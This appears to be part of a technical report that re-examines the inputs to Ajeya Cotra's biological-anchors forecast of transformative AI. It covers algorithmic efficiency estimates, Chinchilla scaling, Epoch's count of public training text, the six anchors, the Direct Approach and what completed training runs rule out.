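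Byrnes objects that 4× a year for seven years would compound to 16,000×, which he finds unbelievable for models that were transformers throughout. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a developer might buy more chips, see chip utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, and have its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work is valuable, but an outsider who already counts the extra chips should not add another 1.5× for algorithms.

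The warning about double counting is sound, but the 16,000× figure is not a fair reading of Amodei, who gave 4× a year as the rate at the time. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68× a year in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be only about 120×.

Other estimates measure the price of using a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so reasoning at length raises a model's measured cost even if each token is cheap. Among the models offering the best value, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5–10 each year.

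Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can host and sell. They then divided out hardware improvements and attributed the remaining fall, about 3× a year, to algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3–18× a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

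The 3× figure measures the fall in the price of using a model, so it does not confirm the pre-training estimate, although the two look consistent. A developer can lower that price by using more compute to train a small model that is cheap to run. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in price.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model, shows how much estimates of efficiency gains depend on what one counts. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and Karpathy puts its training cost at about $73, for three hours on eight H100s. He estimates that OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. By these estimates, the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years.

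Byrnes suggests that the 600 might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from a better learning algorithm, 2.5× from code that uses the hardware better, and 8× from better data. Taking those factors out in turn gives very different rates:

| What remains | Factor over seven years | Yearly multiple | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole fall in cost | 600× | 2.5× | 9 months |
| without cheaper hardware | 100× | 1.9× | 13 months |
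| also without better use of the hardware | 40× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| the learning algorithm alone | 5× | 1.3× | 36 months |

The first row is close to the estimate by Ho and his colleagues, the third equals Hernandez and Brown's rate, and the last equals one of Cotra's own values. None of these matches is strong evidence, because Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, and that trend is general rather than specific to these chips.

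The third row is the right one for Cotra's formula. Her price-performance figure already accounts for the share of peak speed that a run achieves, so better use of the hardware belongs in that figure. Better data counts toward the algorithmic gain because it reduces the number of operations a run needs.

### The efficiency that the forecast needs

The formula needs A(Y), the factor by which progress since 2020 has cut the training compute for a transformative model. The published rates measure several other things:

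| Quantity | Source | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| pre-training compute for a fixed loss | Ho and colleagues | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| the same, rebuilt from experiments, starting from LSTMs | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× |
| the core learning algorithm since 2018 | Byrnes | about 1.3× |
| public recipes and data, in small models | Patel and Han | 1.6× |
| catch-up, across many benchmarks | Epoch AI | 6× |
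| catch-up, including distilled models | Scher | 16–60× |
| training cost, by one developer's guess | Amodei | about 4× |
| running cost for a fixed score, without hardware gains | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× |

The pre-training figures leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which the formula should include. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science benchmarks by as much as they would have with about 10× more training compute. The long-run figures also start too early, because Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms and the transformer was already standard by then. The move away from LSTMs, the largest gain in the experimental account, is therefore part of her starting point and should not be counted as later progress.

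Multiplying the separate gains gives a rough total for 2020 to 2025. Better balancing of model size and data contributes about 3.7×, mixture of experts 2×, and better public data, at 1.5× a year, about 8×, for a total of about 60×, or 2.3× a year. Including a further 10× for reasoning raises the rate to 3.6× a year. Both rates are probably somewhat too high for the gains they include, because those gains overlap, but they omit proprietary data and unpublished methods. About 3× a year is therefore a reasonable central value for the formula, though Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

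Cotra's rates of 1.2× to 1.4× a year look too low unless one excludes gains from data and later training, but it is much less certain how far too low they are. The gain from 2020 to 2025 would be 32× at a rate of 2× a year and 100,000× at 10× a year. Her spending and price figures are not as uncertain.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest attempt to combine the evidence, averages four estimates of efficiency progress to get about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price of running models because he asks how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. That weighting is sensible for his question, but it means the average can't be used directly as A(Y). He finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate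 itself without more chips, more than all his other inputs combined.

Even a better estimate of the rate would be hard to use in the formula if a method's value grows with the size of the run. A forecaster who measures efficiency gains while compute is rising, and then multiplies them by the growth in compute, counts part of that growth twice. If the largest runs stop growing, part of the measured gain stops too, even if researchers keep running as many experiments as before.

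## Measuring the stock of training data

The trends in prices, spending and algorithms affect the right-hand side of Cotra's inequality, while data affects the left, as part of R, the computation it takes to train TAI. Cotra estimated the size of a transformative model, derived the amount of training data from that size, and counted the operations needed to process it. In this calculation, she did not compare the data required with the amount that exists.

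### Data as a consequence of model size

For four of her six anchors, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a formula of this kind:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

The model needs K × P^0.8 data points, where P is its number of parameters and K is a constant. F is the FLOP it performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person takes in during one second. H is the effective horizon length, the size of each data point in subjective seconds. Epoch AI describes H as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

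The exponent of 0.8 means that a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many data points. Cotra based it largely on scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

Her central estimates were 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. The anchor with the shortest horizons has a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, which implies 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of data, or about 30 million years of experience. People read three or four words a second, so this would be roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ tokens of text. That is more than Epoch's later central estimate for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach. The anchors with longer horizons require thousands to millions of times more experience, though much of it could come from models acting in simulated environments.

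Cotra discussed the risk that datasets and environments would not be ready in time, and wrote that a more precise forecast would be somewhat lower because of it, but she left this adjustment out of the model.

### The Chinchilla result

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) revised the scaling laws for dividing a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers had followed this advice loosely, training most of their largest models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size.

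Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. First, they trained models of various sizes for different lengths of time and picked the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted a scaling law in which the avoidable part of the loss is a/N^α + b/D^β for N parameters and D training tokens. Ho and colleagues later extended this law to include a date.

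Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data, so the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

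Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher's score.

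### A later forecast from a cheaper method

In Cotra's model, this discovery delays TAI. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated the delay in a discussion opened by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data it needs by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Training it then takes ten times as much compute, which he thought would add a few years. At the growth rates Cotra assumed after 2025, it would add a little under three years.

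The number depends on the starting point. Cotra's central parameter count is only about 1,700 times GPT-3's, which reduces the factor to 4.4 and the delay to less than two years. But GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens under the new rule, about twelve times what OpenAI gave it, so a forecaster who had set the constant K to match GPT-3 would also have to raise K. nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had used a broad range of exponents, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to parameters or faster. Her forecast therefore already included part of the change.

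Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that the result should bring TAI closer, because developers could now reach any given performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should be sooner. Cotra's forecast moves later instead because she fixed the parameter count by reference to the brain's computation. Its date therefore depends on when a "sufficiently expensive model" can be trained, however good cheaper models become.

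The critics' logic is right, because developers can still train models in Kaplan's proportions, so a better method adds an option and cannot raise the minimum cost of training. The later date follows only if a transformative model must be as large as Cotra assumed and must also have the optimal amount of data for its size. The brain provides little evidence that both are necessary. An animal would need a longer childhood to get more training data, and that has disadvantages that don't apply to a model in a data centre. Evolution may therefore have produced brains that are too large for their data by Chinchilla's standard, and a smaller model with more data might match them.

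One better argument for a delay comes from *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), which compared the two formulas for loss and found that Hoffmann's predicts worse performance than Kaplan's for most combinations of model size and data. Anyone who had used Kaplan's formula to predict the performance of future models should then expect less of them. But Nardo also noted that Kaplan's formula sets no lower limit on loss, so it must fail at very large scales, where the comparison matters most.

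The effect in the other direction was probably modest too. Hilton doubted that the discovery amounted to several years of unexpected progress, and Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the better balance reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. That reduction is equivalent to a year and a half of growth at Cotra's rates.

### Counting the public text

Chinchilla's more lasting effect was to make forecasters ask whether there was enough text to train on. Nostalgebraist had estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available for training. Taking that as a hard limit, Nardo calculated that developers who followed Chinchilla's rule would reach it in December 2023, instead of May 2025 on the previous trend. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, almost five times the estimated limit.

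Epoch's attempt to measure the stock went through a similar revision. In its first version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Two findings published in 2023 undermined the division. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than collections chosen by people, such as books and papers, so far more text counted as good. Other researchers found that a model can learn from the same text several times with little loss. The 2024 version therefore starts from the whole indexed web and adjusts for both:

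| Quantity | Central value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion–1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100–8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2–5 |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Share worth training on | about 20% | 10–40% |
| Gain from repeating it | about 4× | 3–5× |
| Effective stock | about 400 trillion tokens | – |

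The central values for quality and repetition are midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The two adjustments nearly cancel, which hides how little distinct text is left after filtering, only about 100 trillion tokens. (Epoch has also given the effective stock as about 300 trillion, a small difference beside the uncertainty.)

Several of these numbers are uncertain. The method for measuring Google's index implies that it has hardly grown in a decade, which is odd because people add new pages to the web every day. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0–10% a year. The quality range rests mainly on two filtering studies, and there is no accepted measure of text quality. As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text the world's internet users produce. The result, 3,100 trillion tokens, is an upper bound because it includes material that no search engine indexes.

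To project demand, the researchers fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that dataset sizes had grown 2.4× a year, reaching around 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate, datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The researchers averaged this trend with a slower one based on projections of compute. Their median estimate for when a single training run would use the entire stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

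The date is much less uncertain than the stock. If the true stock is four times larger or smaller than estimated, roughly the ends of the range for raw text, the date shifts by only about 19 months at 2.4× growth per year.

### What a run needs

With 20 tokens per parameter, compute of 6 × N × D becomes 6 × D²/20, so the tokens needed for a run of C FLOP are

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of 400 trillion | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
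|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's budget | 3 × 10²³ | 1 trillion | 0.25% | 2.2 trillion |
| Grok 4's budget | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 10% | 91 trillion |
| The 5× trend at the end of 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 32% | 290 trillion |
| A hundred times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 102% | 910 trillion |

These data needs apply to a dense model whose developer uses all the training compute for pretraining, which xAI did not do with Grok 4. If compute grows 5× a year, data needs grow by √5, or about 2.2×, a year. Starting from Grok 4's compute, training runs would reach the limit in the first half of 2028, which agrees with Epoch's median. A model with Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 15 times the effective stock, so developers could not train it on public text alone in the way her formula implies.

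The last column matters because few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling a replication attempt* recommends using the fitted formula to choose the model size and amount of data, since it predicts the loss for any combination of the two. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained at almost 100 times the 20-token ratio, and the 70-billion version at about 10 times. Villalobos and colleagues thought 5 times was reasonable for the largest models, which brings the median date forward by a year.

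### How things stand in late 2026

Published dataset sizes initially followed the trend. In April 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, 2.4 times the total for Llama 3 a year earlier, although some of that text was generated by other models. The leading American developers do not publish their dataset sizes. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. If so, those models each needed at most about 41 trillion tokens, even at 100 tokens per parameter, which is a tenth of the effective stock.

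Developers have several ways to go beyond new public text, and they differ a good deal in how far they stretch the supply:

- **Repetition** is already in the estimate. Developers typically made one to four passes over their data, and further passes bring diminishing returns.
- **Images and video** amount to about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens. If each were worth as much as a token of text, they would raise the stock fivefold and postpone the limit by about two years. They are probably worth less for learning language.
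- **Private text** on social media and messaging services might add a year and a half, but using it would seriously violate people's privacy.
- **Paid writing** is too expensive in bulk. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.
- **Synthetic data** has no obvious ceiling. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

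The difficulty with synthetic data is its quality. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can start to produce uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and the geometry theorem prover AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic proofs alone.

Reinforcement learning extends the same idea to language models. To train this way, developers need tasks, reliable ways to grade them, and experts who can demonstrate the hard ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, an analysis of whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, describes developers reworking good web text, paying experts for worked examples and building training environments. Forethought accepts that training data cannot keep growing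 exponentially, but expects this to slow such an acceleration rather than prevent it, because better software can reach the same capability with less data as well as less compute.

Nothing so far suggests that an overall shortage of public text has slowed the leading developers. This is only a weak test of Epoch's projection, because the median date is still more than a year away and developers may have turned to other methods partly in anticipation of the limit. Shortages of particular kinds of data are a more plausible constraint. For example, a lack of high-quality post-training data helped to keep GPT-5 small, and that shortage could have arisen even with hundreds of trillions of tokens of web text unused.

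A count of tokens helps answer Epoch's question of how long developers can keep enlarging pretraining runs on public human text, but it is a poor measure of the data constraint on AI as a whole. A developer who has run out of useful programming tasks cannot fix that by generating more attempts at the old ones, even though a thousand attempts at one task may contain more tokens than a textbook.

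## The training-requirements distribution, which no dataset measures

The amount of data is one factor in R, the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra estimated R in six ways, each starting from a comparison with biology. She combined the estimates into one probability distribution, weighting each by how plausible she found it.

### Six anchors and a remainder

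| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a model that performs ten times as much computation per second as the brain, with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | the same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
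| Neural network, medium horizon | data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on computation that nature has performed. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, her estimate for the brain, by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity. She multiplied the result, 10²⁴ FLOP, by a thousand because machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She also discounted amounts of computation that developers could already afford, which raised the median further, to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she treated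 the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment during the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors use Cotra's formula for training data, with a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. The three neural-network anchors differ only in horizon length, the amount of experience in one data point. The genome anchor combines long horizons with just 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. She calculated that if they could, a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do would cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had trained one.

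The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and each anchor has a wide spread of its own, so the combined distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The weights are symmetrical around the medium-horizon anchor. The anchors with lower medians have a total weight of 35%, as do the anchors with higher medians and the remainder combined.

For the remaining probability, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop TAI this century. She thought a remainder of 25% was defensible, but she could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Researchers had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used.

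### Why nobody can measure it

Epoch AI fitted its price and compute trends to dozens or hundreds of chips and models, but there are no examples of R to measure. Even the first transformative model will give only an upper limit, because R is the least computation that would have been enough, and a smaller run might have worked. Researchers would also have to convert that run's compute into its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, using uncertain rates of algorithmic progress. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, add that models based on biology usually forecast only the end point. Researchers therefore cannot test the method on earlier milestones.

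The comparison with the brain depends on conversion factors that nobody can observe. Cotra took her figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which Scott Alexander summarises in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal might be equivalent to one FLOP. Carlsmith's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Cotra's formula almost doubles any error here, measured in orders of magnitude, because she assumed that a model performing ten times as many FLOP per second also has ten times as many parameters and so needs 6.3 times as much data. R therefore rises 63-fold, and Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude become about seven in R.

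Horizon length is even harder to measure, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Alexander illustrates it by comparing a slot machine, which shows within a second whether a choice worked, with a new company, which may take ten years. A transformative model would have to learn many skills with different horizons, and no training record contains the average. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, for example, learned with a horizon of about two minutes and beat strong players at a much longer game, mostly through fast tactical play.

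Cotra used a simple calculation to show how much the average horizon can vary. Suppose a share q of the training data goes to skills with a horizon of one second, the same share of what is left goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%, a change that raises R about 150,000-fold.

Cotra's horizon describes the data a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander infers the horizon from task length, using results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor is wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But one reason Cotra gave to expect a low R was that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to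 longer tasks. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next token and can now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

### An upper bound from imitation

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to estimate R without reference to the brain, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They reason that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent at that work. A competent model may still be distinguishable from a person, as when a superhuman Go program plays in a recognisably inhuman way. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's post introducing the idea, therefore presents the method as giving an upper bound on the difficulty of the task, not as a prediction that developers will train TAI to copy people exactly.

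The method measures quality by k, the average number of tokens a judge needs to see before reliably recognising the model. In chess, where each move counts as a token, a model with a k of 250 would usually pass for a grandmaster, because most games last fewer than 250 moves.

Scaling laws connect k to compute. A model's loss L has a floor E, which Barnett and Besiroglu take to be the unpredictability of human text itself. The gap L − E is then the average evidence per token that the text came from a model. An ideal judge adds up this evidence until it is strong enough. For a judge who stops at 90% confidence, their derivation reduces to

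k ≈ s × 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

Here 1.76 is the average evidence needed, in natural-logarithm units, and s is the slowdown, or how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal one.

Chinchilla's gap is about 0.25 under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to recognise it. A human would need roughly 400, using Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53.

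Epoch AI guessed, with 80% confidence, that a transformative model needs a k between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. It based this range loosely on the length of a scientific paper, because its researchers thought that AI able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from human work would probably be transformative. The geometric midpoint of the range is about 21,000 tokens, which requires a gap of about 0.0045. Because the gap shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the 0.15 power of compute, reaching that value takes about 10³⁵ FLOP.

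Since this is an upper bound, Epoch AI moved its estimates two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, which lowers 10³⁵ to about 10³². That figure is for 2023 algorithms. If algorithms improved 3× a year from 2020, it is equivalent to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP with the 2020 algorithms Cotra used, which is a tenth of her medium-horizon median.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method is extremely sensitive to its inputs. With an exponent of 0.15, a tenfold change in k or s changes the compute estimate by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's range for k alone therefore gives a compute range of 13 orders of magnitude before the downward adjustment, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lowest and highest medians. Both k and s come from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and its researchers describe the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

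Another weakness is that the calculation extends the scaling law 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. An error of 1% in E, which is about 1.7, would be nearly four times the gap of 0.0045. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would also need over a thousand times the effective stock of public text.

Imitation also probably does not guarantee competence in science. A model could write a convincing paper about an experiment that nobody performed. If the invented results resembled real ones closely enough, even an ideal judge of text could not detect the fabrication, but the paper would add nothing to knowledge. For such tasks, the estimate may not be an upper bound.

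This method's main advantage over the biological anchors is that experiments could narrow the uncertainty in its inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested paying volunteers to read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it. They also suggested calculating the compute needed for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with what developers used. When Epoch AI built a full forecast on the method, with a median of 2029 in its last version, it still had no reliable data on human judges.

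### A second estimate for evolution

In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt, participants in a mentorship programme run by Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, re-examined the highest anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They first collected other people's criticisms. Several critics argued that Cotra had counted the animals' brains but not the world they evolved in. The compute needed to simulate that world depends almost entirely on its level of detail. A simulation as detailed as the video game Minecraft or current atmospheric models would add at most about 10³⁰ FLOP over a billion years, which is negligible beside the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Simulating every molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP or more.

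Another criticism is that evolution may have been lucky on Earth. People can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, so evolution may usually need many more attempts than it needed here. Ege Erdil of Epoch put the correction for this effect at between zero and six orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt based their own estimate on energy, developing another of Erdil's ideas. They took the energy that the Earth absorbed from the sun over a billion years and estimated how much computation it could have powered. Erdil had started from the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, but Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain, or of the whole body, reasoning that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the planet does on average.

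| Efficiency assumed | Upper bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Human body | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Human brain | 6.1 × 10⁴⁰ | 8.7 × 10³⁷ |

Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are slightly below Cotra's median, and their best guesses are about 1,000 to 6,000 times lower. But the estimate depends heavily on how much of the energy Earth absorbs is counted. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. If all of it for a billion years had powered computation as efficiently as a 20-watt brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total would be about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, millions of times more than either upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting evolution into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed.

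Accepting their best guesses would hardly change Cotra's median. The evolution anchor would move from 10⁴¹ to about the level of the long-horizon anchor, which is still well above the middle of the distribution. This would mainly affect the chance of TAI late in the century.

The scale of evolution's computation is a simpler reason to doubt that it is a useful guide. By Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at one time together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Grok 4's training run, the largest with an estimate, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which equals 50 seconds of evolution.

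### What completed runs rule out

Completed training runs can show that a given amount of computation was not enough. Cotra argued in 2020 that if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, or a few orders of magnitude more, could produce a transformative model, some rich company would probably have trained one. She therefore cut the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, left it unchanged above 10²⁷, and tapered the reduction in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's.

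Grok 4's physical FLOP count adds little to that cut. But R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, so it should be compared with Grok 4's effective compute, which depends on how fast algorithms improved in the five years to 2025.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Comparison with the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 × 10²⁶ | a twentieth of the lifetime median |
| 1.26×, Cotra's three-year halving | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | a sixth of the lifetime median |
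| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12 times the lifetime median |
| 10× | 5 × 10³¹ | 5 times the short-horizon median |

Better algorithms therefore make the test stricter. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's curves reach that level around 2030, the year by which she gives TAI a probability of 8%. The absence of TAI therefore rules out roughly 8% of her distribution, including more than half of the lifetime anchor, and moves the median to what was the 54th percentile. At 10× a year, the test would rule out at least half of both the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which is at least 12.5% of the whole distribution.

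Cutting off the distribution at the amount of computation already tried would overstate the evidence, because a run can use enough computation and still fail to produce TAI if its developer chose the wrong task or lacked the right data. The economic effects also take time to appear. Cotra's standard was that a transformative model would raise the rate of economic growth tenfold, and she imagined a model trained in 2020 doubling the size of the economy by about 2024. Observers therefore cannot yet use growth statistics to rule out the newest models, and have to judge them by what they can do.

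Barnett and Besiroglu used a smoother update for the Direct Approach. They treated the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as the largest run grows, then updated on the years that had passed without it, including one in which the largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP. They acknowledged they had no principled way to choose how smooth the update should be.

Failed training runs, however large, also provide no evidence against the highest anchors, so they can narrow the distribution only by ruling out low requirements, which moves it upwards.

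### Whether the width matters

Barnett argues in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that such a wide distribution should barely reduce anyone's uncertainty. He accepted it as a useful rebuttal to people who thought AI was centuries away. But before 2020 he thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still thought so after reading the report.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on timelines. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that developers will probably go from having too little computation to run a human-sized model to having as much as even conservative estimates require, all within this century. Barnett replies that this depends on Cotra's optimistic price trend. With her conservative settings, developers do not get close to the evolution anchor by 2100.

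Alexander gives two reasons why the choice of anchor matters little. First, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. Second, training compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude whichever anchor is used, so the rate of growth matters more than the exact amount required.

The second reason is easy to test. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by one order of magnitude every 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

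| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years per order of magnitude | Years from short- to long-horizon median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, with spending growing only as fast as GDP | 1.7× | 4.3 | 30 |
| The superforecasters' rates | 2.0× | 3.4 | 24 |
| Cotra's rates just after 2025 | 2.35× | 2.7 | 19 |
| Astral Codex Ten's figure for recent growth | 10.7× | 1.0 | 7 |
| Training compute at 5×, algorithms at 3× | 15× | 0.85 | 6 |

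At Cotra's rates, Barnett is right. Covering the 26 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ takes 70 years, not much less than the range Barnett started with. At 15× a year it takes 22 years, and an error of one order of magnitude in R shifts the forecast by ten months instead of nearly three years. Alexander's reply is therefore sound as long as growth stays fast. Even then, the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half the gap Alexander says developers have to close.

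His point about cancellation follows from the symmetry of Cotra's weights, but it applies only to the median. Dropping the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would remove most of the probability of TAI before 2030, which matters a lot to anyone preparing for an early arrival.

In 2022 Alexander tried a version of the test in Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. However, he also changed the trends. Slower hardware progress and a lower ceiling on spending pushed the date back, while faster algorithmic progress brought it forward, so the small shift does not show that the weights are unimportant.

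Fast growth is also unlikely to last long enough to cover the whole distribution. Five years of 15× annual growth would take effective compute from Grok 4's 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025 to about 10³⁵ in 2030, just past the medium-horizon median. Around then, limits on money and chips will probably slow the growth of training runs. If spending then rose only with GDP while prices and algorithms improved at Cotra's rates, reaching the long-horizon median would take another 13 years and the evolution median another 26. Choosing among anchors that put R below about 10³⁵ FLOP therefore shifts the date by a few years at most, but choosing among higher anchors can still shift it by decades.

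## What happens when measured inputs replace the assumed ones

Cotra's spreadsheet with revised inputs, and a later model built on the same idea, have produced dates from about 2030 to about 2090. In several of these revisions, unmeasured inputs moved the date at least as far as the measured trends did.

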